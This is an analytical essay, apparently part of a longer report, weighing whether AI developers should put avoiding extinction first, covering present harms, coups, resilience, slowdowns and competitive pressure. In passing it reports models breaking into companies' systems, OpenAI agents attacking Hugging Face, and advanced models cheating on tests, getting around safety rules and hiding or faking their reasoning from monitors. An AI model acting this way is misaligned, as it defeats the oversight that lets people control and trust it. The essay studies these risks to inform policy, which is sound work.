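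*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes taking the computing power from capabilities research instead. In its example, that research falls from 66% of a company's computing power to 20%, while 51% goes to serving customers. Users could then keep the AI they already have and would mainly give up faster improvements to it.

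## Other harms that compete for the first place

Someone can accept that AI might cause extinction and still think developers should put other harms first. Governments can already use facial recognition to track people, criminals use AI to write convincing scams, and anyone can make fake pornography of a real person. Critics of prioritizing extinction argue that such harms should rank first, or at least equally, because they are certain while extinction is speculative.

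### Harms that have already begun

Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) responded to the signatories of the 2023 statement on the day it appeared, in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* They argued that signatories who believed current AI systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone should shut down their data centers at once, and that those who thought the danger depended on some future scientific advance should first deal with growing inequality, threats to freedom and other urgent harms.

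Lazar and colleagues assumed that most signatories thought runaway AI was still a way off, but Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% is for the coming decade. Extinction is now harder to dismiss as a distant problem, and the companies have a harder time explaining why they keep building AI. Urgency also depends on how long a solution takes. If superintelligence is ten years away and learning to control it takes ten years, the work has to start now.

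Richards and colleagues objected that attention is limited, since governments can pass only so many laws each year and researchers can study only so many problems. They claimed that putting extinction first may weaken work on known harms, but that putting known harms first does not weaken work on extinction. The second claim is doubtful, because a team that spends its time removing bias from hiring software has not learned how to control a superintelligence. They did accept that some research serves both purposes, such as work on detecting manipulative behavior in models.

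The certainty of present harms doesn't by itself put them first. Even at the median superforecaster's 0.38%, the risk of extinction from AI amounts to about 32 million expected deaths. A better argument for putting present harms first is that developers know more about how to reduce them. A company can count the scam messages its filters block, but it can't tell whether it has prevented an extinction. If only people now alive count, a safeguard that is certain to save 1,000 lives does as much good as cutting the chance of extinction by one in eight million, a change too small for anyone to measure.

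Arvind Narayanan, one of the three who posed the 2023 dilemma, has since developed the objection with Sayash Kapoor, a fellow computer scientist at Princeton. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they call catastrophic misalignment speculative, meaning that further research might show the risk is zero. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032. The asteroid was either on course to hit or not, and further measurements settled the matter. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that organizations give a system important decisions only after it has proved reliable in less important ones, so a system that followed instructions too literally to be safe would fail early. The 2026 break-ins weaken this argument, because the models got into real companies' computers without anyone deciding to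 trust them with that access.

Narayanan and Kapoor think that if AI turns out to be a normal technology, like electricity or the internet, inequality, mass surveillance and the decline of the free press matter far more than catastrophic risks. But some harms on such lists are also uncertain. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), they note that US unemployment was below 5%, and that employment was rising even in some jobs that had seemed vulnerable to AI. Mass job loss is therefore also partly a forecast, although copywriters and translators have already lost a lot of work.

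AlgorithmWatch takes a milder position in *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025), which treats long-term risks as serious but rejects artificial general intelligence as the sole focus of debate. A developer could agree and still make avoiding human extinction its top priority.

### The distraction experiments

Some critics go further and say talk of extinction makes people neglect other harms. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) calls the fear of extinction "primarily" an "ideological distraction". Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this claim on the public in three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants. They registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to pick out favorable results afterwards.

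Three experiments took place in February, May and June 2024. The first involved 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. In each experiment, one group read five headlines and opening passages about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Other groups read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real news items in the style of the *New York Times* so that the texts would differ in topic but not in style. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

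The table shows how reading about existential risk changed the ratings compared with the control group. An asterisk marks a change that remained statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests, and a dash means no result.

| Rating | Scale | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1–5 | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
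| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1–10 | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 1–10 | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines made people more worried about existential risk without making them consistently less worried about anything else. The only sign of distraction was the fall of 0.42 points in May, which was not quite statistically significant after the correction and did not recur in the larger June experiment. Participants also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

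This is good evidence against the idea that a few alarming articles crowd out people's other worries. It is much weaker evidence about what happens inside a company. Participants could rate every danger highly, but a manager can't assign the same hours of an engineer's time to both alignment and fraud. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar point about institutions, noting that the experiments don't show how talk of extinction affects funding, expertise and the attention of regulators.

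Prioritizing extinction risk could reduce or increase a company's work on present harms. Suppose 60 of its 100 safety staff work on present harms. If the company moves 30 of them to extinction risk, work on present harms falls by half. If it instead doubles its safety staff out of concern about extinction, and 80 of the 200 work on present harms, that work grows by a third. To find out which happens, researchers would need staffing and computing figures for each kind of work over several years. A single total for safety, such as Anthropic's 6% of research computing, doesn't show how much goes to each.

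### Power in a few hands

There is a strong case for ranking AI-enabled coups beside AI takeover as a danger. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes how senior people in a company or government could get exclusive access to AI with superhuman abilities in hacking, persuasion, planning and weapons development. They could use it to build up their power until they were able to stage a coup.

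A coup of this kind and an AI takeover both begin with AI far more capable than people, but in a coup the AI seizes power for the people who control it rather than for itself. Ambitious people could carry out a coup even if their AI had no unintended aims, which a takeover requires, and success at alignment could make that AI more obedient. A coup attempt could also lead to a takeover. A commenter on the forum version of *AI-enabled coups* argued that people attempting a coup would probably make it very easy for misaligned systems to seize power.

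Power could also become concentrated without a coup. Elections could continue but stop mattering. Hadshar told Qureshi in an interview that checks and balances developed over centuries to work at human speed, and that a small group with a vast AI workforce might get around them.

Many safeguards against people using AI to seize power also help prevent extinction. Davidson and colleagues want AI projects to audit their models for secret loyalties, meaning hidden instructions to serve a particular person. Such audits could also uncover aims that nobody intended. The two goals conflict over who should control the most powerful systems. Davidson and colleagues recommend sharing access among several parties and having governments buy critical systems from several independent suppliers, whereas a developer that put preventing extinction first might favor a single, closely guarded authority.

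Putting extinction first could justify secrecy or monopoly. A company that thinks only it can build superintelligence safely has a reason to build it first, hide its methods and support rules that keep others out. *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (O'Sullivan, 2025) criticizes technology leaders for presenting themselves as the only people who can keep humanity safe from their own creations. Lazar and colleagues compared the industry leaders who signed the 2023 statement to people who profit from bringing fire and expect the public to trust them as firefighters.

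Suppose putting one company in charge of all frontier AI would cut the chance of extinction from 10% to 8%, but raise the chance of permanent rule by a few from 3% to 6%. A developer that put avoiding extinction first would support the plan. Anyone who thinks permanent rule by a few is more than two-thirds as bad as extinction should oppose it. Nobody knows the real numbers, and the company that would gain the power has a motive to choose numbers that favor the plan. It could show good faith by letting outside auditors inspect its models and conduct while keeping dangerous methods from its rivals.

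### How ordinary harms could add up

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes decisive existential risks, such as a sudden AI takeover, from accumulative ones, in which smaller harms gradually weaken society until it can no longer recover. For example, disinformation might make people distrust public health advice, job losses might reduce the taxes that pay for hospitals, and AI-assisted hackers might shut some hospitals down. A country might survive each of these alone, but after all three together, a pandemic would kill far more people than it otherwise would have.

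The frequency of shocks matters as much as their size. Suppose society needs two years to repair the damage from one shock. Society recovers fully if a shock comes every three years, but if one comes every year, half the damage from each shock remains when the next arrives, and the total keeps growing. Gabe and Shimi (2026) argue in *The Destabilising Effect of Technology* that society can no longer reliably absorb technological shocks, and that destructive uses of a new technology are easier to find than constructive ones.

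People could also lose control gradually, without a disaster. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and former team lead at Anthropic, argued that this could happen even if every AI did exactly what it was told. If AI did almost all the work, governments would depend less on citizens for taxes and soldiers, and would have less reason to listen to them. Machines talking to each other would also increasingly shape culture.

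These gradual routes make it harder to separate present harms from extinction risk, because the same disinformation can hurt people now and make a later catastrophe more likely. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds that autonomous AI behavior, misuse, weak organizations and competition can reinforce one another. One AI expert surveyed for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) said the biggest misconception about catastrophic risk was that it comes from rogue AI rather than from slow structural harms.

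Narayanan and Kapoor, however, consider gradual harms extremely serious but unlikely to be existential. A slow collapse of society would probably leave survivors, so accumulative risk is a better reason to worry about existential catastrophe than about extinction. A developer also has to judge which harms add to the danger, because if it counted every harm as a step towards extinction, putting extinction first wouldn't help it decide which harms to address first. A biased hiring tool is unjust but adds little to the risk of collapse, while a model that helps people attack power grids might add a lot.

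### Resilience

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call resilience, society's ability to withstand shocks and recover from them, the most neglected defense against the risks of AI and think it should become central. They sort views of AI by whether they take seriously its power to transform society and the obstacles that slow its effects, such as regulation and the habits of organizations. Many AI chief executives take only AI's power seriously. So do some of the industry's strongest critics, who concentrate on slowing AI down because they expect superintelligence to overcome the obstacles. Other people take the obstacles seriously but use them to protect existing institutions from change.

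Kapoor and colleagues want more work that takes seriously both fast progress in AI and the slower processes that limit its effects. In medicine, for example, AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years, so they ask how trials could become faster. Their view of AI has also moved closer to that of the people they criticize. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor called the usual idea of superintelligence incoherent. They now expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the prospect of AI automating AI research. The two sides still disagree, mainly about which defenses would work.

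Kapoor and Narayanan take computer security as their model. The internet made possible worms that spread from machine to machine and did billions of dollars of damage. In their essay on government intervention, they point out that companies responded by building safer browsers and operating systems, repairing flaws faster and paying people to report them, and that society did not restrict access to computers. They want similar help for schools, hospitals and power grids. They also want better screening of orders for synthetic biological material, which would obstruct terrorists whether or not they used AI.

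They think governments have neglected resilience because it requires new laws, funding and cooperation among many agencies, whereas a president acting alone can restrict a few AI companies. Researchers have also given it less attention. *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (2026) says that work on AI safety tends to focus on making harm less likely rather than on helping society absorb it. This may be changing, since *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) has a section on societal resilience, including ways to identify AI agents and track their reputations.

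The chance of a catastrophe is the chance that something goes badly wrong, multiplied by the chance that society then fails to contain it. If these are 10% and 20%, the chance of a catastrophe is 2%, and halving either one halves it. Alignment reduces the first chance, and resilience reduces the second. Resilience would help least against a superintelligence that searched for a way around every defense, and nobody can recover from extinction. But resilience would be useful even if superintelligence never arrived. Governments, hospitals and other businesses have to do most of the work, so a developer that favors resilience still has to decide how cautiously to build its own models.

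### Four measures compared

Much of the conflict between these goals depends on the particular measure. The table compares four.

| Measure | Preventing extinction | Preventing present harms | Preventing concentration of power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Helps | Helps | Helps |
| Testing before release | Helps, but too late for internal use | Helps, but misses problems that appear in use | Helps if testers look for secret loyalties |
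| Withholding model weights | Helps | Mixed | Mostly hurts |
| Slowing development | Helps if rivals slow down too | Helps with new harms only | Depends on who slows down |

Incident reporting is the easiest measure to agree on. Narayanan and Kapoor include it among the measures that would help however AI develops. Current records are poor because the AI Incident Database relies on news reports and misses incidents that journalists don't cover. The goals could still conflict over what companies must report. A rule limited to events that might have killed many people would cover a model that escaped its test environment, but not a hiring tool that rejected women. A broader rule would avoid this conflict but require more paperwork.

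Testing before release also serves every goal, but different goals call for different tests, which compete for time and staff. Tests also miss some failures. A sepsis prediction tool from the medical software company Epic seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. Preventing such harms requires monitoring after release. For extinction and coups, by contrast, a test just before release may come too late. The Singapore Consensus warns that developers use their most capable models internally first, without external oversight. During that period, a model could try to escape, or an executive could use one to attempt a coup.

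Preventing extinction conflicts most sharply with preventing other harms when developers decide whether to publish model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Once weights are published, anyone can copy the model and remove its safeguards, and nobody can recall it. A developer worried about extinction therefore has reason to withhold them, but doing so leaves control of the technology with a few companies and makes it harder for outsiders to study the models. Narayanan and Kapoor add that when many products rely on the same model, one flaw exposes them all, as happened when worms spread through Microsoft Windows. Publishing weights can also reduce some present harms while worsening others, because open models help independent researchers find bias but also help people make fake pornography. Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that open models are at most a few months behind the best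 closed ones, so one company's decision to withhold weights may gain little time. Developers can reduce the conflict by giving several independent groups deep access to a model without publishing it.

Slowing development would give safety researchers time to work and workers, courts and schools time to adapt. *AI-enabled coups* suggests that fear of coups might persuade people to support a slowdown when the evidence of misalignment does not. But a slowdown would do nothing about scams and surveillance that rely on existing models, and it would delay benefits. Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing down can provide valuable time, but they object to making the status quo a goal in itself, which they think opponents of self-driving cars do. If every frontier developer slowed down, governments and the public would have time to build checks on their power, but if all but one did, the remaining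 developer would gain the kind of lead that makes a coup possible.

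## Whether a company can put survival first and still build

A company that wants above all to avoid human extinction might seem obliged to stop building frontier AI. Anthropic's founders thought otherwise. The argument that a careful company should take part has three premises:

1. Other companies will build the technology whether or not the careful company does.
2. Extinction is less likely if a careful company leads than if a careless one does.
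3. The careful company does not speed up the race so much that the extra danger cancels out the benefit of its care.

### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the chance of extinction is 20% if the careful company stays out. If it enters, it has a 30% chance of leading, and the risk is then 10%. If a rival leads instead, the risk is 20% plus *a*, the extra danger from a faster race. The overall risk after the company enters is:

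0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × (20% + *a*) = 17% + 0.7*a*

Entry lowers the risk below 20% only if *a* is less than about 4.3 percentage points. It lowers the risk to 18.4% if *a* is 2 points and raises it to 21.2% if *a* is 6 points. The table shows how the limit on *a* changes with the other numbers.

| Company's chance of leading | Risk if it leads | Entry helps if *a* is below |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 10 points |
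| 30% | 10% | 4.3 points |
| 10% | 10% | 1.1 points |
| 30% | 15% | 2.1 points |
| 30% | 20% | Entry never helps |

The last row describes a company that wrongly believes it is more careful than its rivals. It would be no safer than they are, so any extra speed would make things worse. The limit also falls, from 4.3 points to 3, if a faster race adds as much risk to the careful company's own work as to its rivals' work. It rises to 6.3 points if rivals copy enough of the company's safety methods to cut their own risk by 2 points.

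A company can therefore put survival first and still build. All three readings of "top priority" allow it to enter when doing so lowers the total risk, and absolute priority requires it to. But absolute priority would also require the company to leave if its best estimate of *a* rose above the limit.

### Rivals, care and speed

The premise that others will build anyway is easy to defend when applied to one company at a time. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that Amodei estimates the leading American developers are usually only a few months apart, and that Chinese models seldom trail them by more than six to 12 months. If Anthropic closed tomorrow, a rival would probably reach the same capabilities soon afterwards.

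If each company keeps going only because the others do, they could all stop at once, so the premise is weaker for the companies as a group. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, accepts that "if we don't do it, then someone else will" helps explain the companies' behavior, but he denies that it excuses them. He also doubts that China's leaders are any more eager than America's to destroy the world.

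Amodei defends the second premise by arguing that the chance of disaster from building AI is not fixed, because whether a developer loses control of a model depends on how carefully it trains the model, how well it can see what is happening inside, and whether it will hold the model back when something looks wrong. The 2026 break-ins partly support this, since a correctly configured test would have kept Anthropic's models off the internet.

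They don't show that care would be enough for a superintelligence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate" for what is coming. If the risk were 90% with a careless leader and 88% with a careful one, the premise that a careful leader is safer would be true but of little use. A company with a 30% chance of leading would reduce the risk by an average of only 0.6 percentage points, so it would do more harm than good if its work added one point to the danger.

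Anthropic may also be less careful than it appears. Joe Benton left its safety team in August 2026 to join METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems and companies' safety practices. Anthropic has had no incident as severe as OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face, but Benton attributes this partly to luck in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026). He thinks competition pushes every frontier developer to invest too little in safety, because the consequences of falling behind are too severe.

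The premise about speed is the hardest to defend. Ortutay reports that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, with much of the increase due to help from AI. METR did not measure how this affects other companies, but a leader that doubles its speed gives its rivals a reason to hurry. Amodei concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

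The industry's history also counts against the premise. Häggström recounts that DeepMind's founders wanted to create superintelligence for everyone's benefit, that OpenAI's founders shared this ideal but distrusted DeepMind, and that distrust of OpenAI led to Anthropic and xAI. Each group may have been right about the company it distrusted, but an argument for one careful company to enter has helped produce four competitors, and they cannot all be the most careful. Nobody has measured how much danger each one added, and a company deciding whether to enter has a motive to underestimate the danger it would add.

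### Leaving or stopping

In October 2026, Yoshua Bengio published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026), an open letter to researchers at those companies. He says that safety work inside the companies is not slowing the race enough, partly because it can conflict with their main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He rejects the claim that America must reach self-improving AI before China, and each company's belief that only it would use such AI morally. He thinks neither country and none of the companies are ready to build it safely.

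Bengio writes that "no level of risk of catastrophe is acceptable." Taken literally, this gives avoiding catastrophe absolute priority, with all the difficulties that brings. His practical advice doesn't depend on the literal reading, because he thinks the present risk is far from tiny. He objects to building AI under pressure from shareholders and rivals, but not to building it at all. He founded LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal that is trying to build AI that won't scheme against people, and says Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to its work.

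One objection to leaving is that if the most worried people go, less worried people will make the decisions. Bengio acknowledges that staff have far more information and resources than the public, and says he isn't judging those who stay. Whether leaving helps depends on what each person could do inside and where they would go. A safety researcher with a say over releases might do more good by staying, while one who mainly makes products easier to sell might do more at LawZero. People can also leave a developer and keep working on its safety, as Benton did by moving to METR.

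Someone can also think that a careful company should never have entered and still want it to stay. In the invented example, suppose entry has already added 3 points to the risk and leaving would not undo this. If the company leaves, the risk is 23%. If it stays without adding any more speed, the risk is 0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 23%, or 19.1%. Bengio could reply that the company will go on adding speed as long as it competes. If that speed added more than a further 5.6 points, staying would be worse than leaving.

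Yudkowsky and Soares want everyone to stop. The title of their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in effect denies the second premise, because it makes no exception for a careful company. In a passage Mowshowitz quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Soares says one side of expert opinion puts the chance that AI destroys civilization at 2–20% and the other at over 90%. If engineers disagreed like this about a bridge, he says, "it'd be closed immediately". He thinks human security measures would be useless once AI was rapidly improving itself, so the only way to deal with that danger is to avoid reaching that point.

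The comparison is persuasive about what society should do, since authorities would close any bridge with even the 2% risk that optimists estimate. It is less helpful to a single company, which can stop its own work but can't stop other developers the way an authority can close a bridge to everyone.

### Competing on safety

Amodei writes that when he entered the field he was unsure whether to work on AI at all. Anthropic's founding idea was that a company could lower the risk from the whole industry by showing that careful development was possible and could succeed commercially. Other companies could adopt the safety techniques it published, and its detailed analyses of the risks could help the public oversee the industry. Amodei calls this the "Race to the Top".

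He says it works partly through hiring. When recruits tell him they chose Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz likes this but says candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may praise whatever they think it values, which would give its rivals a false idea of what matters to recruits.

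Amodei denies that the Race to the Top means building safe AI before others build unsafe AI, but he accepts that it works better for the leading company, which can influence others more strongly. Mowshowitz takes this as an admission that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence to set an example. That goes further than Amodei does, though Amodei's position does give Anthropic a reason to stay in front. Amodei acknowledges in a footnote that a company can also set an example from behind, though less powerfully. A company worried about *a* could therefore give up some of its lead and keep part of its influence.

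Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but points out that Anthropic is winning that competition. In a companion post, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he argues that Amodei's moral concerns and self-interest cannot be aligned, and notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock market listing. The company went ahead in November and raised $81 billion. Amodei may still be sincere, since someone who believes in the Race to the Top needs money to stay near the front. But until safety and profit conflict, it is hard to tell which of them a company is ultimately pursuing.

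### Slowing down together

Many people inside the companies would like all of them to slow down at once. In late July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of frontier developers signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and political tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". A country or company that slows down needs such tools to check that others have done the same.

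The signatories wrote that society may need the option to buy time, though they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They said that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Nolan (2026) explains in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signatories want a neutral body that can hold every company to the same rules at the same time.

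Signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement, and Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In an early count that Mowshowitz reproduces, about 10% of Anthropic's employees had signed, compared with 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's. These shares are small, but the organizers seem to have concentrated on senior staff.

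The statement's wording let people with very different views sign it. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that coordination was necessary for survival because "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". His colleague Micah Carroll thought the world might soon want an indefinite ban. Dean Ball, also at OpenAI, did not know whether slowing down would ever be necessary but thought it negligent not to have a plan. The statement is therefore strong evidence that insiders want the option to slow down, but it does little to show that they would agree on when to use it.

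Amodei went further on September 12, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors and that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face as a coordinated swarm. He feared that within six to 12 months a similar swarm could take over much of the internet's computing equipment and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

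He had opposed slowing down in 2023 because he didn't see what researchers would do with the extra time. He wrote that studying the models of that period to learn about dangerous AI was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can deceive people and attack computers, so researchers can learn much more from them. He now believes that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

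Amodei's plan has three steps, and Anthropic committed itself to only one of them. It promised to give outside evaluators, such as those from METR, ongoing access similar to an employee's so that they could check whether it kept its safety commitments. The other steps are for companies in democratic countries to agree, with their governments' help, on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, and for those governments to seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Amodei compares the evaluators to bank supervisors, but Karpf objects that bank supervisors are effective only because governments can impose serious penalties.

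In his November 30 essay, Amodei partly answers this objection by proposing a law. Companies would have to assess the risks each time they started training a new frontier model or using one internally, and report serious incidents publicly. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models, and every frontier developer would have to let evaluators work inside the company. The government could block a model's training, internal use or release if it posed an unacceptable danger to the public. Companies would also have to wait, at first for perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much more capable model to improve future models. States could pass stricter laws in most areas, and obeying the law would not protect a company from lawsuits.

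In the same essay, Amodei announced several steps that Anthropic was taking alone. The company delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that no security incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also adopted an experimental 14-day version of the waiting period. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) adds that the company paused the general release of new advanced models.

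These steps are actions, not just statements, and Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. It is less clear how much they hurt the company. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, so there is no clear sign that investors objected, although other news may have moved the price.

Amodei still rejects a pause as "infeasible and undesirable". He thinks that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that it can be built safely. The first reason counts against a unilateral pause, but much less against an agreement that also binds China.

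### How long a slowdown would have to be

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, replied the next day that Amodei's plan is a step in the right direction but too small. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, because researchers are more than a year or two from knowing how to align a superintelligence. America's lead over China is much shorter than the slowdown required, so success would probably require an international agreement.

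The group modeled how much delay each of Amodei's measures would bring.

| Measure | Who would adopt it | Expected delay |
|---|---|---|
| 60–90-day waiting period | Required by law | About 2 months until AI fully automates AI research; 3.5–5 months until it can do nearly all white-collar work |
| 14-day waiting period, if it continued | Anthropic, as an experiment | About 2 weeks and 4 weeks |
| Six-week training delay | Anthropic | 2–3 days until dangerous capabilities |

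These are medians from very uncertain forecasts. The six-week delay has so little effect because Anthropic's other research continues during it. But Amodei mainly wanted to improve security and alignment before training, and a delay could do that without holding back capabilities at all. Under the earlier rule, a year's delay must cut the risk of extinction by 0.75 percentage points to offset the deaths it allows, so a delay of two or three days would need to cut it by only about 0.005 points.

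Lifland and his colleagues want companies to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that America is serious. They think America should then try very hard to negotiate a slowdown. Development should resume only if China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as possible without losing. Even they would build if others were going to build anyway, but only after trying to find out whether that was true.

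The main disagreement is about how long alignment will take. But even Amodei's shorter slowdown would be hard for America to manage alone. He wants an extra year or two, and by his own numbers America's lead over China is rarely more than six to 12 months. He hopes to restrain China by limiting its access to advanced chips, and Mowshowitz agrees that this could help. If it didn't, the slowdown would depend on China's cooperation.

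### Imposing the risk on others

The case for taking part also does not address whether a company may risk people's lives without asking them. Häggström imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump an opening drawbridge, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Any sensible passenger would refuse. An AI company offers much larger benefits, but it puts eight billion people's lives at risk without asking them and cannot reliably estimate the danger.

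Häggström wants collective consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. In 2025 he found none of this in place. He does not demand that everyone agree, either here or in his later reply to Bostrom.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, made a similar demand in an open letter in October 2025. The letter called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was both broad scientific agreement that developers could do so safely and "strong public buy-in". More than 50,000 people had signed it when the AI Safety Newsletter covered it.

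A defender of careful companies could say that reckless companies are already putting the public at risk. In the invented example, everyone faces a 20% risk if the careful company stays out, and people would presumably rather face 18.4%. This is a fair reply if those are the only two options. But the public might prefer that no company build the technology, and a company that takes part without asking the public helps make that less likely. Its claim to be acting for the public is much stronger if it also supports laws that would let the public stop it, as Amodei's proposed law would.

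An extinction risk that someone would accept once may be unacceptable if it is repeated with each new model. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said he would accept at most a 2% risk of extinction from continued AI development, a limit he calls his Faust parameter. Häggström warns against applying such a limit to each model separately, because if every release carried a 2% risk, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases.

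He also thinks developers should have to show that the risk is small before they release a model. Before the first nuclear test in 1945, physicists considered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They judged this very unlikely but wrote that more work was highly desirable, and the test went ahead. Häggström sees a parallel with GPT-4. In a 2023 report, OpenAI concluded that the model probably couldn't yet copy itself and gather resources, but called for further research. It released the model anyway. Both judgments turned out to be right, but nobody outside the projects had a say in whether they were good enough.

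### Models that may be too dangerous to release

By November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were divided internally over whether to keep building. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on accounts from more than two dozen people familiar with the debates. They said that both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed these could be released safely. In internal tests, the models had been difficult or impossible to contain.

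The researchers worried most about two problems. Developers train models by rewarding success on tests, and more capable models are better at earning the reward by cheating, including by getting around safety rules. Researchers also check a model's written reasoning for signs of danger, but Mills's sources say the most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a false version for the people monitoring them.

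Some employees thought the problems could be fixed. Others wanted the companies to keep future frontier models internal or stop training new ones. Several feared that executives would put profit ahead of safety. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might hold back even if doing so hurt the company, but that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

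The sources were anonymous, and Mills gives no count of how many employees hold each view. But Anthropic's point about internal use is correct. One of the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. Withholding a model reduces misuse by the public, but it does little to prevent loss of control while the developer uses the model for research. It also leaves only a few people in control of the most powerful AI.

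Internal use would also weaken the case for competing on safety. A company that sells only its older models earns less money to stay at the frontier, and customers cannot reward the safety of a product they never see. If it uses its best model to build the next one, it may speed up the race while losing much of its influence over how other companies develop AI. Anthropic's 14-day wait limits this only slightly. Stopping new training would address the danger more directly, but a company that stopped alone would have to rely on its rivals not to overtake it.

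## Why one company's priority can weaken when others do not share the work

A company that does safety research pays the full cost, while its rivals share the benefit. If it makes avoiding human extinction its top priority and they don't, it can fall behind, and the pressure to keep up can gradually change what it is willing to do. A joint research programme, in which several developers fund, staff or direct safety research under agreed rules, might relieve some of this pressure.

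### Leaving the work to others

A public good benefits people who did not pay for it, and one person's use leaves no less for others. Published safety research is a public good. If one company publishes a better way to detect deception in a model, its rivals can use the method for free without taking anything away from the company.

Suppose two companies can each contribute to safety research. Each contribution takes 3 units of value from the company that makes it and gives 2 units to each company, including the contributor. The table shows one company's net gain or loss.

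| | The other contributes | The other doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| It contributes | +1 | −1 |
| It doesn't | +2 | 0 |

Suppose two companies can each put 3 units into shared work, and each contribution returns 2 units to both companies. A company that contributes alone loses 1, but if both contribute, each gains 1. Whatever the other company does, though, each is better off by 1 if it doesn't contribute. If both consider only their own gain, neither will contribute and neither will gain anything.

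The table applies only if two contributions are worth twice as much as one. If both companies do the same research, the second contribution adds nothing, and each company pays 3 for a benefit of 2. If they share one project and pay 1.5 each, both end up 0.5 better off than with no research. If the project goes ahead only when both pay, neither can benefit without paying.

A company that puts survival first might value the contribution at 4 instead of 2, and would then make it alone at a cost of 3. If it did this every year, after five years it would have spent 15 that its rival could spend on chips and staff. The company would get the research done, but it would also help its less careful rival move ahead.

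Some safety research also advances AI capabilities, so it is not a pure public good. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, writes in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that the company's progress on alignment has been "very intertwined with general AI progress". One of his examples is monitoring a model's written reasoning for signs of danger, which became possible only when developers built models that reason in writing. Publishing work like this can help a rival build a better product, which gives a company another reason to keep it secret. But research that makes a model more reliable can also earn the developer money, which makes free-riding less of a problem.

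### A race between teams

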